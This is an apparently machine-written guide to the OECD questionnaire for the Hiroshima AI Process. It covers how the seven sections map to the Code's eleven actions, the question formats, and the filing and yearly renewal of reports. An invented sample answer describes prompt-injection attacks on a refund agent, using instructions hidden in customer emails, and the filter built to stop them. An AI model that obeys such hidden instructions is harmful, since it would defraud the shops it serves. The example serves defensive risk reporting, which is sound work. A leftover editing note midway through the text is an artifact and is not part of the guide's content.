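# The OECD questionnaire for the Hiroshima AI Process: its seven sections, question formats and yearly reports

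## How the seven sections cover the Code's eleven actions

The Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework is a voluntary public questionnaire in which organisations describe how they manage the risks of advanced AI systems. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs it for the G7 to monitor how organisations apply the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct (the Code), which recommends eleven "actions" to developers of the most advanced AI.

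The G7 began the Hiroshima AI Process in May 2023, under Japan's presidency. G7 leaders issued the Code on 30 October 2023, along with a statement and a set of guiding principles, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *G7 Leaders' Statement on the Hiroshima AI Process* (2023). The Code is voluntary, but in it the G7 promised to work on "monitoring tools and mechanisms". In 2024, under Italy's presidency, the group asked the OECD to develop them, according to the G7's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024).

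The OECD tested a draft that summer with twenty organisations from ten countries, including start-ups, large technology companies, universities and AI auditing firms. The pilot ran from 19 July to 6 September 2024, according to the OECD's *Towards a Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process Code of Conduct Reporting Framework* (2024), but the Italian presidency gives 9 July as the first day.

Version 1 of the questionnaire opened on 7 February 2025, according to the OECD's *How the G7's new AI reporting framework could shape the future* (2025). Version 2.0 replaced it on 28 May 2026, after a second pilot with organisations from seven countries (OECD, 2026). The OECD rewrote the questions for version 2.0, partly to suit smaller companies and partly to cover agentic AI (systems that plan and act with some autonomy). It kept the seven sections, their titles and their stated links to the Code.

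### The eleven actions

In the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, each action has a one-sentence heading, with anything from a paragraph to more than a page of detail beneath it. In plain words, the G7 asks organisations to:

1. identify, evaluate and mitigate risks across the whole life of an AI system;
2. find and fix vulnerabilities after deployment and, where appropriate, deal with incidents and patterns of misuse;
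3. report publicly what their systems can do, where the limits lie and which uses are appropriate;
4. share information and report incidents, with other developers and with governments, civil society and academia;
5. develop, implement and disclose policies for AI governance and risk management, including privacy policies;
6. invest in physical security, cybersecurity and safeguards against insider threats;
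7. develop and deploy ways to authenticate content and show its provenance, such as watermarks, where technically feasible;
8. prioritise research and investment that reduce societal, safety and security risks;
9. prioritise AI that addresses the world's greatest challenges, such as the climate crisis, global health and education;
10. advance and, where appropriate, adopt international technical standards;
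11. manage the quality of data, and protect personal data and intellectual property.

The details of the eleven actions overlap a good deal, although their headings look like separate subjects. Privacy comes up under Actions 1, 3, 5, 8 and 11, and research under Actions 1, 7 and 8. An organisation that runs a bug bounty (payments to outsiders who report flaws) is following the advice in Action 2, but its process for handling those flaws fits equally well under Action 6.

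### Which Section carries which action

The OECD lists actions in brackets after the title of each section. These action labels are identical in version 1 (*Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*) and version 2.0 (*Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*). Version 1 numbers its questions by section and letter (2d, for example), while version 2.0 numbers them consecutively from 1 to 31.

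| Section | Subject | Action label | Questions in version 1 | Questions in version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Risk identification and evaluation | 1, 4, 6, 10 | 1a–1h | 1–6 |
| 2 | Risk management and information security | 1, 2, 4, 6, 10, 11 | 2a–2h | 7–14 |
| 3 | Transparency reporting on advanced AI systems | 3, 4, 5, 10, 11 | 3a–3e | 15–20 |
| 4 | Organisational governance, incident management and transparency | 2, 4, 5, 10, 11 | 4a–4h | 21–25 |
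| 5 | Content authentication and provenance mechanisms | 7, 10 | 5a–5b | 26–27 |
| 6 | Research and investment to advance AI safety and mitigate societal risks | 1, 7, 8 | 6a–6d | 28–29 |
| 7 | Advancing human and global interests | 9 | 7a–7d | 30–31 |

The labels make 26 links between Sections and actions. Action 10, on technical standards, has the most, with links to Sections 1 to 5. This is because the G7 encourages organisations to use standards when they develop testing methods (Section 1), cybersecurity policies (Section 2), public reporting (Section 3) and provenance mechanisms (Section 5), and adds "other measures", which leaves room for governance (Section 4). Action 4, on information sharing, appears in Sections 1 to 4. Actions 1 and 11 have three links each, Actions 2, 5, 6 and 7 have two each, and Actions 3, 8 and 9 have one each.

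The number of links shows how widely an action is spread across the questionnaire, which helps in finding the relevant answers, but it is a poor guide to how much an organisation has to write about each action. Action 10, on standards, has five links, yet in version 1 only two questions (1g and 4h) and the last sentence of a third (5b) are about standards. Action 3 has a single link, but question 3a, with its three sub-questions on public documentation, is almost entirely about that action.

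### Why a Section gathers several actions

The pilot draft, the OECD's *Reporting Framework for the International Code of Conduct* (2024), had a simpler plan. It followed the Code action by action and placed the G7's text for each action above the related questions, so respondents could see which recommendation each question came from. But this made the draft long, with 53 numbered questions, and repetitive, because the actions overlap.

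Fourteen of the twenty pilot organisations suggested consolidating repetitive questions, the OECD found, more than made any other suggestion. The G7 placeholder

(Correction: delete the unfinished sentence just above, which contains a broken marker. The paragraph continues here.)

The G7 planned to streamline the questionnaire while keeping it aligned with the Code. Version 1 has 39 lettered questions, grouped by theme.

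The wording of the draft and version 1 shows how some questions were merged. In question 2g of version 1, the first sentence of the part on vulnerability management comes from the draft's questions on Action 6. The second, on acting together with other stakeholders, comes almost word for word from those on Action 2. Section 6 combines the draft's questions about research under Actions 1, 7 and 8, and is labelled with those three numbers.

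This saved respondents some repetition, but it weakened the link between an answer and the Code, because the labels apply to whole Sections rather than single questions. Question 12, for example, is in Section 2, which is labelled with six actions, so an answer to it could relate to any of the six. The wording of a question usually makes one or two actions far more likely, but readers may disagree about which. Even in Section 7, which has a single label, the match is uncertain, because question 7a of version 1, on research to maximise the benefits of AI, was under Action 8 in the draft.

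### Where the labels and the questions do not match

Some sections are labelled with an action that none of their questions address. Section 4 is labelled with Action 11 in both versions, but its questions cover oversight, staff training, incident records, the sharing of research and the use of standards, not data quality, privacy or intellectual property. In version 1, Sections 2 and 3 are labelled with Action 10 but have no question on standards. Version 2.0 partly fixes this in Section 2, where tick boxes under questions 11.A and 12 mention recognised security standards, but Section 3 still has nothing on standards.

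The rewriting also created a gap between Section 6's label and its questions. Question 6b of version 1 covered research into content authentication and provenance, which justified the Action 7 label on Section 6. In version 2.0, the OECD moved this topic to question 27.C in Section 5 but kept the label on Section 6, where the closest item is now a tick box for research on "information integrity".

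Some sections also cover actions that their labels omit. In Section 1, question 1e of version 1 covers incentives for people who disclose vulnerabilities, and questions 3 and 4 of version 2.0 cover reporting channels and incentives. These topics are the substance of Action 2, but the section has no Action 2 label. Similarly, Section 4 asks about sharing research and best practices on risk (question 4g in version 1, 24 in version 2.0), which is part of Action 8, but it has no Action 8 label. This mismatch is milder because Action 4 also mentions shared best practices.

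The OECD blog post *Inside AI risk management* (November 2026) says that the seven themes "collectively cover the 11 actions". This is true of whole actions, since each of the eleven has at least one matching question in both versions. However, some labels may be inaccurate, and some recommendations within an action may have no question.

When completing the questionnaire, it makes sense to answer the question and treat the label as background. An organisation that wants to describe its data protection governance in Section 4 can use the optional comment field at the end of that section in version 2.0. Someone judging a report should be even more careful, because scoring Action 11 by label would bring in five answers about boards, training and incident logs, and would mark an organisation down for leaving out something the OECD never requested.

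### Action 11, question by question

To find everything on one action, a reader therefore has to go through the questions themselves. Action 11 is a good test case because the G7 makes several recommendations in a few lines. The table lists these recommendations beside the relevant questions.

| Part of Action 11 | Pilot draft | Version 1 | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data quality and harmful bias | O1 | 2d | 7B |
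| Preventing disclosure of confidential or sensitive data | O2 | 2f | 10, 10A |
| Privacy | O3 | 2f, 3c | 10, 10A, 17, 17.A |
| Intellectual property, including copyright | O4 | 2e | 9, 9.A, 9.B |
| Transparency about training data | None | 3d | 18, 18.A |
| Compliance with applicable legal frameworks | O5 | None | No separate question |

Version 1 has five questions on Action 11, with three in Section 2 and two in Section 3. Question 2f combines two questions from the draft, one on privacy and one on systems that reveal sensitive data. Question 3d, on the sources of training data and data annotation, has no counterpart in the draft. It fits Action 11 because the G7 lists transparency among the appropriate measures for that action.

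Question 3c could belong under Action 5 or Action 11. It covers privacy policies for personal data, user prompts and the outputs of AI systems, which fits Action 11. However, the G7 recommends disclosing such policies under Action 5, and the OECD put the question there in the draft. Section 3 is labelled with both actions, so the labels don't show which one applies. An assessor can reasonably count the answer towards both, provided that the same rule applies to every report.

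Version 2.0 covers the same subjects at greater length. Question 9 repeats the old question on intellectual property word for word, then adds one list of tick boxes on training data (9.A) and another on outputs that may infringe copyright (9.B). Question 7B covers data quality and "fairness", where version 1 and the Code have "harmful bias". Comparing an organisation's answers across the two versions therefore takes some care, since a company could describe in 7B how it filters its data without discussing bias.

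Details relevant to Action 11 also appear outside the sections labelled with it. Question 2, in Section 1, has a tick box for personal data protection assessments, and question 2.A gives privacy and compliance as examples of criteria for deciding whether to deploy a system. Question 28, in Section 6, has a box for research on data quality and representativeness. A search for "intellectual property" or "IP" can also return irrelevant results. Part of question 2g in version 1 concerns an organisation's own valuable IP and trade secrets, such as unreleased model weights (the numerical values a model learns in training). Protecting these is a security matter under Action 6, whereas Action 11 is about respecting rights, including those of people whose work may be in the training data.

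The recommendation to comply with applicable legal frameworks has the weakest coverage. Question O5 in the pilot draft was about how an organisation manages compliance across jurisdictions, but Version 1 has no such question. Version 2.0 mentions the law in places, such as the tick boxes on lawful data use under 9.A, but it has no general question on compliance either. The stray label on Section 4 may be left over from a plan to put the compliance question there, since it would fit well among questions on governance. That is a guess from the wording of the drafts, and the label may equally be a mistake.

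An organisation's role also affects how much of Action 11 its version 2.0 report covers. The OECD recommends questions 7, 10 and 17 to everyone, question 9 to those who build models or applications, and question 18 to model developers. A hospital that only uses an AI product can follow these recommendations exactly without writing anything about copyright or the sources of training data.

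## Preparing, filing and renewing a report

To file a report, an organisation checks that it is eligible, chooses one or more roles, drafts its answers and submits them online. The OECD then publishes the report, and the organisation updates it every year. The OECD's instructions conflict on which questions are compulsory, what the OECD checks and how strict the yearly deadline is.

### Eligibility and roles

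According to the OECD's FAQ, an organisation can file a report only if it is based in a country that belongs to the OECD, belongs to the Global Partnership on AI (an intergovernmental partnership linked to the OECD), or adheres to the OECD's Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence.

These conditions exclude organisations in some countries whose governments support the Hiroshima process. Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, a study for the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy & Technology, counted 13 such countries, including Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates. The 13 also include Bulgaria, Croatia and Cyprus, but the EU itself adheres to the Recommendation, and the study did not settle whether that is enough to make their organisations eligible. A company in one of those three should ask the OECD whether it can take part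 before it starts writing.

Version 2.0 opens with a required question about the organisation's role. The options are model developer (designs, builds and trains models), application developer (builds products or services on top of models), deployer (puts those products to use) and "other". An organisation can tick all that apply. Stating its size is optional.

Icons above each question show the roles for which the OECD recommends it. Twenty-one of the 31 questions carry all three icons. The OECD recommends every question to model developers except question 26, on telling end-users that they are dealing with AI, and every question to application developers except question 18, on the sources of training data. It recommends only 22 to deployers, leaving out questions 3, 4, 8, 9, 12, 16, 18, 19 and 28.

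However, under the FAQ on the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* page, the latest version as of June 2026, organisations "must answer all questions". If that rule applies literally, the recommendations seem to have no purpose. The safe course for a deployer is to tick "not applicable" for the nine extra questions, which all offer that option (in question 9, only in the two sub-questions). The OECD has published reports like this before. Bogen and colleagues found that in 2025 TELUS Digital marked several sections as not applicable because it does not deploy advanced AI systems.

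### The answer formats

Version 2.0 mixes several formats, often within one question.

| Format | Example | What the respondent does |
|---|---|---|
| Tick boxes | Question 2, on finding risks | Ticks any of 17 practices, or adds others |
| Yes/no with a follow-up | Question 22, on staff training | Chooses yes, no or not applicable, and after a yes describes the training in 22.A |
| "Always-on or ad hoc" table | Question 6, on collaboration | Marks whether work with each of 11 groups, from employees to the general public, is permanent or happens as needed |
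| Required free text | Question 1A, on thresholds for severe risks | Describes the thresholds, or the decision criteria used instead |
| "Not applicable" | Question 4, on incentives to disclose risks | Ticks the box if the organisation has no such programme |
| Role recommendation | Question 18, on sources of training data | Answers if it is a model developer; others may answer where relevant |
| Tools and metrics | The field under question 5, on technical standards | Names the tools or metrics it uses |

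Most questions have a tools and metrics field, which refers to the OECD's online Catalogue of Tools and Metrics for Trustworthy AI. Respondents can also propose additions to the catalogue there.

An answer of "Not applicable" to Question 4 is ambiguous. The question has no box for "none", so a company that could run a bug bounty but has chosen not to gives the same answer as a company for which one would make no sense. The first company can explain its choice in the comment field at the end of Section 1.

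The OECD marks required fields with an asterisk, but does so inconsistently. Every follow-up in Section 4 has one, but none of the nine sub-questions in Sections 5 to 7 does. Based on the asterisks in the Word version, a company could answer "yes" to question 27, on labels and watermarks, without explaining how it uses them. However, the FAQ's rule about answering all questions suggests that the follow-ups are required too, so a careful respondent will fill them in.

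### Fewer questions, but more to fill in

Version 2.0 has eight fewer main questions than version 1. Counting the sub-questions gives a different picture.

| Section | Version 1: questions | Version 1: sub-questions | Version 2.0: questions | Version 2.0: sub-questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| 2 | 8 | 5 | 8 | 12 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| 4 | 8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
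| 6 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 7 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 39 | 8 | 31 | 43 |

Version 1 has 47 labelled items and version 2.0 has 74, not counting individual tick boxes. These totals somewhat overstate the growth, because version 1 often combined several questions into one. Question 1e, for example, covers risk metrics, reporting channels and incentive programmes in a single text box. Still, the OECD (2026) called version 2.0 "streamlined" at the launch, which describes the effort of answering better than the length of the form. Respondents can tick a box in a few seconds, without having to work out what the OECD wants to know, as they must with a blank text box.

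### Why the OECD moved away from open questions

Version 1 had one question marked as yes/no (1d), free text almost everywhere else and no page limit. To examine the results of this format, Bogen and colleagues read the 24 reports filed by late November 2025, collected 110 survey responses and interviewed people who had designed the questionnaire or worked with it.

The reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages, according to the list that Bogen and colleagues compiled. The shortest came from Data Privacy and AI, a German consultancy with fewer than ten employees, and the longest from Microsoft. Company size only partly explains the difference, since Anthropic's report had 10 pages and that of MGOIT, a tiny Romanian firm, had 22.

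The reports' differences in scope matter more than their differences in length. Thirteen organisations described practices across the whole company, ten combined company policy with documentation of particular models, and one wrote mainly about its models. Eight wrote primarily as developers and six as deployers, while the rest took mixed or other approaches. A reader comparing two reports may therefore find one company's general policy in the first and another's tests of a single model in the second.

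The answers also tended to be general. For instance, companies reported having privacy policies but gave little detail on how they keep personal information out of training data. Bogen and colleagues partly blamed the wording, since many questions asked "Does your organization do X?", which a respondent could answer without describing X. About a third of the reports relied heavily on links to outside pages. Some links added detail, but others replaced the answer.

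There is still a good case for open questions, because the 24 organisations included model developers, telecoms operators, consultancies and a South Korean preparatory school. Readers would have learned very little about the school from a fixed list of practices suited to Google, and such a list might have discouraged the school from filing.

In spring 2025, Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi interviewed people from 11 of the first 19 organisations to file, mostly those who had drafted the answers (*Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework*, 2025). Many found the intent of some questions unclear and did not know how much detail to give. Those whose companies both develop and use AI were unsure which role to write from. Several interviewees called the questionnaire repetitive and too long, and some suggested a word or page limit. Others valued the questionnaire's vagueness,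 because the OECD's broad definition of "advanced AI systems" let them report on small language models or AI agents without worrying whether these qualified.

Both studies have gaps. The 11 organisations interviewed were all large companies, seven Japanese and four US, so the interviews offer no direct evidence about small firms, which version 2.0 is meant to attract. Bogen and colleagues recruited survey respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, and researchers were the largest group among those who gave an affiliation, so the survey is a weak guide to what companies in general think. The counts of scope and length are more reliable because they come from the reports themselves.

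Bogen and colleagues recommended a mix of structured and open questions, with clear guidance on which ones apply to which role. Version 2.0 has both. The OECD was already redesigning the form when the study appeared in January 2026, so the study may have confirmed the plan more than shaped it. OECD staff give a similar reason for the new format, saying that tick boxes and text together let readers see how many organisations report a practice and how they carry it out.

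### What tick boxes fix and what they leave open

With tick boxes, every organisation responds to the same list in the same words. To find out how many companies used outside red teams in 2025, a reader had to read every report and decide whether phrases such as "external evaluation" counted. Version 2.0 has a box for outside red teams under question 2.

The scope of an answer can still be unclear. Under question 15.A, organisations tick what they publish "for any of your AI products", so a company with fifty products can tick a box if it publishes that information for only one. Questions 8 and 10 have similar wording. An organisation with several roles also gives a single set of answers, so a reader cannot tell whether a tick refers to the models it trains or to the products it buys from others.

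An empty box is also ambiguous, because the organisation may not follow the practice, may prefer not to disclose it, or may have described it elsewhere. In questions 8 and 11, the OECD expressly allows respondents to skip the boxes and describe their approach under "other", so counting ticks will underrate organisations that do so.

Tick boxes also do not show whether a practice is in use or only planned, which was one of the complaints about version 1. Respondents can say in question 26.A whether a measure is planned or in testing, but answering is optional and the question covers only one topic. Version 2.0 does not require test results or error rates, although Bogen and colleagues had suggested adding quantitative measures. The few figures the OECD requests include an optional estimate, at the end of Section 3, of the staff time and money spent on compliance.

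A respondent can fix much of this in the free text by naming the product or model that each important ticked answer applies to and giving the date the practice began.

Version 2.0 makes rankings of reports more likely, which submitters may not welcome, because a tick-box form is far easier to score than 60 pages of prose. When Ema and colleagues presented a sample ranking at a meeting in Tokyo in June 2025, some participants objected strongly, fearing that crude scores would discourage organisations from taking part. Ema and colleagues came to share the worry, and warned auditors, rating agencies and journalists that companies might start writing their reports to score well.

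### Drafting the answers and reusing evidence

The OECD provides a blank Word version of the questionnaire so that colleagues can work on the answers together. The OECD's *How to complete the HAIP Reporting Framework*, which dates from the pilot of version 2.0, says the form takes about three to four hours to complete, depending on the information available and the coordination needed. Even four hours allows just over three minutes for each of the 74 items, which is realistic only for an organisation that already has the material at hand.

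The interviews with submitters to version 1 support this reading. Ema and colleagues found that some companies mostly rearranged information they had already published, while others had to collect new data. Several Japanese companies had significant difficulty explaining the process to other departments and coordinating with them. But many interviewees also saw the coordination as a benefit, because departments that rarely spoke to each other had to agree on who was responsible for what.

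Reusing existing documents can save a lot of work, but pasting in a link is a poor way to do it because web pages change or disappear, which alters any report that depends on them. Bogen and colleagues advise organisations to answer within the form, even if that means copying text from elsewhere, and to add a short explanation to any link.

Companies that already comply with EU rules have done some of the work of preparing a report. In June 2026 the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), a French AI safety organisation, compared version 2.0 with the EU's AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose AI. It found that the EU rules cover the subjects of 80% of the questions, and that 58% of those questions have "strong or partial alignment", according to the OECD's *Bridging frameworks* (September 2026).

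Multiplied together, those figures mean that 46% of all the questions align at least partly with EU requirements. CeSIA's figure combines strong and partial matches, so a company could probably answer a smaller share by copying from its EU paperwork. Material prepared for a regulator may also contain confidential details that should not appear in a public report. The OECD warns that taking part does not count as compliance with any other framework.

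### Submitting, and what the OECD checks

The OECD accepts answers only through its online form, not as a Word file. Respondents can save their work and return to it later, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* page. On the version 1 portal, the person filing had to create an account with a name, a professional email address and a job title, which the OECD used to authenticate the answers.

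By submitting, an organisation confirms that it has all the internal authorisations it needs and accepts responsibility for anything it discloses, even by accident. The OECD publishes the answers without redacting them. Legal and security staff therefore need to see the final text before the organisation submits it.

The OECD's two descriptions of its own checks are hard to reconcile. According to its FAQ of June 2026, OECD staff verify that the organisation is based in an eligible country, that it has answered all the questions and that its links work, but they do not assess the substance. But on 30 November 2026, the disclaimer on the page of published reports read: "The OECD does not review, screen, verify, or redact the content of submissions". An earlier disclaimer, from March 2026, did not include that sentence.

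The two statements can be reconciled if "content" means the substance of the answers and the checks in the FAQ are only administrative. Taken literally, though, the newer statement rules out even a check for blank answers. Anyone judging a report should assume that the OECD has not confirmed any of its claims, and should test its links for themselves.

An organisation that commits to the Code and completes the questionnaire also appears under the "HAIP Brand", a list of participants with their names and logos. The OECD neither endorses these organisations nor certifies that they comply with the Code. Under the FAQ, it can ask them for non-public supporting information or for extra submissions between reports, and it can delist an organisation on any of four grounds:

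- the organisation turns out not to be based in an eligible country;
- it has not completed the questionnaire for more than a year;
- it does not respond in time to a request for an extra submission;
- it acted out of line with its report, or knowingly gave inaccurate information.

Only the last ground concerns whether a report is true. The OECD does not verify the substance of reports, so it would presumably learn of a false answer from someone else, such as a journalist, a customer or a former employee.

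### Renewing the report

According to the FAQ, organisations must complete the questionnaire "at least every 12 months". However, the OECD only "encouraged" organisations to update their reports annually when it published the first ones in spring 2025, and "invited" them to do so when it launched version 2.0 (OECD, 2026). On the strictest reading that fits all three statements, an organisation must report yearly to stay on the HAIP Brand list, and the OECD may remove a late organisation but does not have to.

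The OECD accepts reports throughout the year. The dates it has announced are cut-offs for its own analysis. Organisations originally had to file by 1 September 2026 to be part of the next analytical review, but the OECD has since announced that reports submitted by 15 January 2027 will inform its forthcoming analytical report. An organisation that misses this cut-off can still file, but the OECD's findings may not reflect its answers.

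On 30 November 2026, the OECD's public list had 25 reports from 2025 and 35 from 2026. Sixteen of the 25 organisations that filed in 2025 had filed again in 2026. This count includes Google, which the list does not name. Each year has one US entry without a name. The 2025 entry must be Google, because every other organisation is accounted for. The 2026 entry is very probably Google too, but if it isn't, the count is 15.

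Only two of the 16, Hitachi and Infosys, filed again within 12 months. The other 14 had published their first reports by 23 April 2025 and did not file again until June 2026 at the earliest, at least 13 months later. The change of version probably explains much of the delay, since few companies would fill in a long questionnaire that was about to be replaced. In March 2026, just before most of these reports were a year old, the OECD announced on its *Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* page that version 2.0 would be available "shortly".

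That excuse is weaker for the nine organisations that had not filed again by 30 November: ABEJA, ai21, Amazon, KYP.ai, Milestone, Preferred Networks, SoftBank, TELUS Digital and West Lake. All nine were past the 12-month limit, though ABEJA by less than two weeks. Five of them (ABEJA, Amazon, KYP.ai, Preferred Networks and SoftBank) were among the more than 50 organisations that had pledged in May to complete version 2.0.

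Their old reports were still on the public list, so a listed report may be out of date. This doesn't prove that the OECD has waived the rule, since the FAQ mentions removing organisations from the HAIP Brand page but not deleting their reports. The reporting period, which the OECD gives by quarter, is a better guide to a report's age than the publication date, because all 31 reports submitted between June and September 2026 have the same publication date, 2 October.

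Some of the submitters whom Ema and colleagues interviewed doubted that a yearly update was appropriate. Bogen and colleagues suggested tying updates to major events, such as a serious incident or a large jump in a system's capabilities. Organisations can already file again before a year has passed. Hitachi filed its second report about seven months after the OECD published the company's first.

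## Answering the questions on risk, testing and security

Section 1 covers how an organisation finds risks and judges how serious they are, while Section 2 covers what it does about them. If a company's testers trick its chatbot into revealing a fictitious customer's address, the company describes the test under question 2 in Section 1 and the repair under question 12 in Section 2. Using a fictitious customer is a precaution, which the company describes under question 8, also in Section 2.

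These two Sections hold almost half of the items in version 2.0 and are likely to take a similar share of a respondent's time.

### When is a risk "unreasonable"?

Question 1a of version 1 was about how an organisation defines or classifies types of AI risk, "such as unreasonable risks". An organisation could answer by listing categories without explaining what would make a risk unreasonable.

In version 2.0, the OECD split this question in two. Question 1 covers classification and has tick boxes for practices such as keeping an internal list of risk types, following an outside framework, or adding safety measures once a system reaches a dangerous level of capability. Question 1A is a required text box about the thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated", may count as unreasonable.

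"Unreasonable" used to describe a type of risk and now describes a level of risk. Under the new wording, a risk above the threshold is unreasonable only if the organisation's safeguards have not reduced it enough. A full answer therefore has to state the threshold and explain how the organisation decides that its safeguards are adequate.

The OECD mentions two kinds of threshold in a footnote. A capability threshold concerns what a model can do, such as giving serious help to someone who wants to make a biological weapon. Companies that signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments in 2024 should have an answer ready, because their promise to set thresholds has almost the same wording as 1A. A severity threshold concerns how bad a harm is, how many people it affects and whether it is reversible. This kind suits deployers better, since few of them measure the capabilities of the models they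 use.

An organisation without formal thresholds can describe its decision criteria instead. It can also give examples of situations where its systems could pose an unreasonable risk, and explain how its safeguards become stricter as capabilities grow.

Here is a thin answer to 1A, invented for illustration:

> We take severe risks seriously. Our AI committee reviews high-risk systems against international best practice and does not approve any system that poses an unreasonable risk.

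This is circular, because it uses the word "unreasonable" without defining it. Almost any company could submit the same text. An informative answer, also invented, might look like this:

> We sell an AI agent that handles refunds for online shops. We treat the risk of fraud as unreasonable if more than 1% of simulated attacks succeed, or if one attack could cost a shop more than €100. In our first test, 31 of 500 attacks succeeded, mostly through instructions hidden in customers' emails, and refunds had no upper limit. We added a filter for hidden instructions and capped automatic refunds at €100. When we repeated the test, 2 attacks succeeded. Our head of risk approved the release on this evidence and can switch off automatic refunds at any time.

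With this answer, a reader can compare the results with the threshold. The success rate fell from 6.2% to 0.4%, and the cap addresses the second condition. However, the company repeated attacks that it had just learned to block, so a new set of attacks might succeed more often. An assessor can raise this objection only because the company described its test.

A model developer could follow the same pattern by naming a dangerous capability, the test for it, the result that triggers extra safeguards and the safeguards themselves.

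Real answers can be less detailed than the first example. Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), filed under version 1, answers 1a only by referring the reader to the "Risk Identification" section of the company's Transparency Hub. Fifteen of the 16 answers in Sections 1 and 2 only direct the reader to other pages, and the remaining one is "yes". The report doesn't mention Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a public policy with capability thresholds, until Section 4. The company filed again under version 2.0 in 2026, so the 2025 report shows what the old question allowed, not how the company now answers 1A.

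### Finding risks and deciding on release

Question 2 lists 17 practices for finding risks before and after release. They include tests, such as red teaming and benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), and sources of information, such as incident reports from other organisations. The OECD added tests in under-represented languages to the list to reflect a commitment that AI companies made in New Delhi.

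A tick beside "independent third-party red teaming" does not show how much access the testers had or what they found. Those details fit best in 2.A, a required text box about how the organisation decides to deploy a system. The OECD asks there who has the authority to decide, what evidence they need, who must sign off and which safeguards must be in place first. It also asks for any caveats about the metrics.

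Question 2.A improves on question 1c of version 1, which covered how an organisation tests whether a system is ready to leave development but not who makes the decision. A good answer makes clear whether the people who want to release a product can overrule the people who tested it. "Our governance board reviews all launches" doesn't show this, since the board may only give advice.

Question 2.B covers incident reports. In version 1, organisations only had to answer yes or no to whether they used such reports to identify risks. Now they have to explain how the reports help them spot new problems, update risk assessments and trigger corrections. An organisation would answer this better with one concrete case than with a description of its procedure.

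### Hearing from outsiders

Questions 3 to 6 cover the part other people play in finding and judging risks. Under question 3, organisations state whether they receive reports of risks and incidents from third parties, share such reports, or both. They then mark, in a table of 12 groups from employees to the general public, whether each group has permanent access to the reporting channels or gets it when relevant. The text boxes that follow cover how the organisation decides on access, where people can send reports and what information it shares.

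The OECD does not recommend question 3 to deployers, which is odd because the OECD also says they typically have day-to-day control over an application. A hospital that deploys a diagnostic tool, for example, may notice a fault long before the developer does. A deployer with a reporting channel therefore has good reason to answer the question anyway.

Question 4 covers incentives for people who disclose problems. The options include paid rewards, recognition, research grants and "safe harbor", a promise not to take legal action against people who report flaws in good faith. Safe harbor can matter more than money to a researcher who has to break a system's terms of use to test it.

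Question 5 is about technical standards for assessing risk, and respondents mark whether they use them, contribute to them, or both. "Use" could mean anything from reading a standard to holding a certificate for it, so an organisation with a certificate should say so and name the part of the business the certificate covers.

Question 6 covers collaboration on risks with "broad and potentially cascading socio-economic impacts", a phrase that replaces version 1's "systemic risks". Organisations have to give examples in 6.A, and a joint test with a named university is more informative than membership of an industry body.

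### From risk management to cybersecurity

Section 2 opens with a table of six stages in the life of an AI system: planning and design, data collection and processing, building the model, verification, deployment, and operation. In question 7, organisations write their practices beside each stage and may leave irrelevant stages blank. In 7A, they explain how the practices work together, how often they review them and what triggers a review. Question 7B is about data quality and fairness.

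The OECD dropped question 2b of version 1, a useful question about how testing informs the actions an organisation takes on risk. That step connects Section 1 to Section 2. Parts of the question remain in 2.A and 2.B, but an organisation can now list its tests in one section and its safeguards in the other without explaining how the tests led to the safeguards.

Question 8 lists 15 security measures for testing, such as cutting a test system off from the internet, limiting its use of resources and simulating dangerous abilities instead of enabling them. These measures matter because a red team tries to make a system misbehave. Version 1 also covered when testing takes place in a secure environment, which respondents can now add under "other".

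Two of the intellectual property boxes under 9.A look more like legal arguments than safeguards. One is for training that makes "non-consumptive use" of data, and the other is for data cleaning as part of a "transformative" process. AI companies use similar arguments in US copyright disputes. Ticking these boxes means taking a public position on a contested legal question, so lawyers should see this part of the draft early.

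The first box under 9.B covers restrictions on intimate images made without consent, unauthorised deepfakes and close copies of protected works. The question is about copyright, but a company that blocks only the intimate images could tick the box.

Question 10, on privacy, lists four measures: information about data practices, security controls such as encryption, settings for business customers, and privacy-enhancing technologies. The last group includes differential privacy, which adds random noise so that results reveal little about any one person. No box specifically covers a model repeating personal details from its training data, so an organisation that tests for this should describe its tests in 10A.

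The OECD divides question 11, on cybersecurity, into policies (11.A), technical controls (11.B), valuable assets such as model weights (11.C) and insiders (11.D). Under 11.C, an organisation can tick secure storage for weights, access logs and confidentiality agreements. Question 11.D includes staff vetting and monitoring for unauthorised access. In version 1, the OECD asked only whether the organisation had an insider threat detection programme. The organisation gives its main measures in a required text box, 11.E.

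All four lists have a box for responsibilities that the organisation has "delegated contractually" to its model or infrastructure providers. This makes sense for a small company that rents everything from a cloud provider. But the provider cannot vet the company's own staff, so ticking only this box under 11.D is hard to justify if those staff can access sensitive data.

Version 1 covered how often an organisation reviews its security measures, but 11.A only has a box for reviewing them "regularly". An organisation can give the interval in 11.E.

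Because the reports are public, a company should not describe its defences so precisely that it helps an attacker. It can safely say that only a small group of designated staff can reach its unreleased model weights, that it logs every access and that an outside firm tested these controls in a given month. It can keep the names of the staff and the firm's detailed findings private.

Question 12 covers the handling of reported flaws from receipt to repair, with checkboxes for investigation, patches, tests of the patches and searches for similar flaws. It has no separate text box, so respondents have to enter typical repair times under "other".

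Question 13 is about monitoring after release. It has boxes only for monitoring, analysis of root causes, emergency controls on AI agents and "other". An organization can tick the monitoring box whether it checks a dashboard once a month or reviews suspicious activity around the clock. It can explain which it does in the optional comment field for Section 2, which comes right after this question.

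### Where the two Sections overlap

Several topics come up in both Sections, from slightly different angles.

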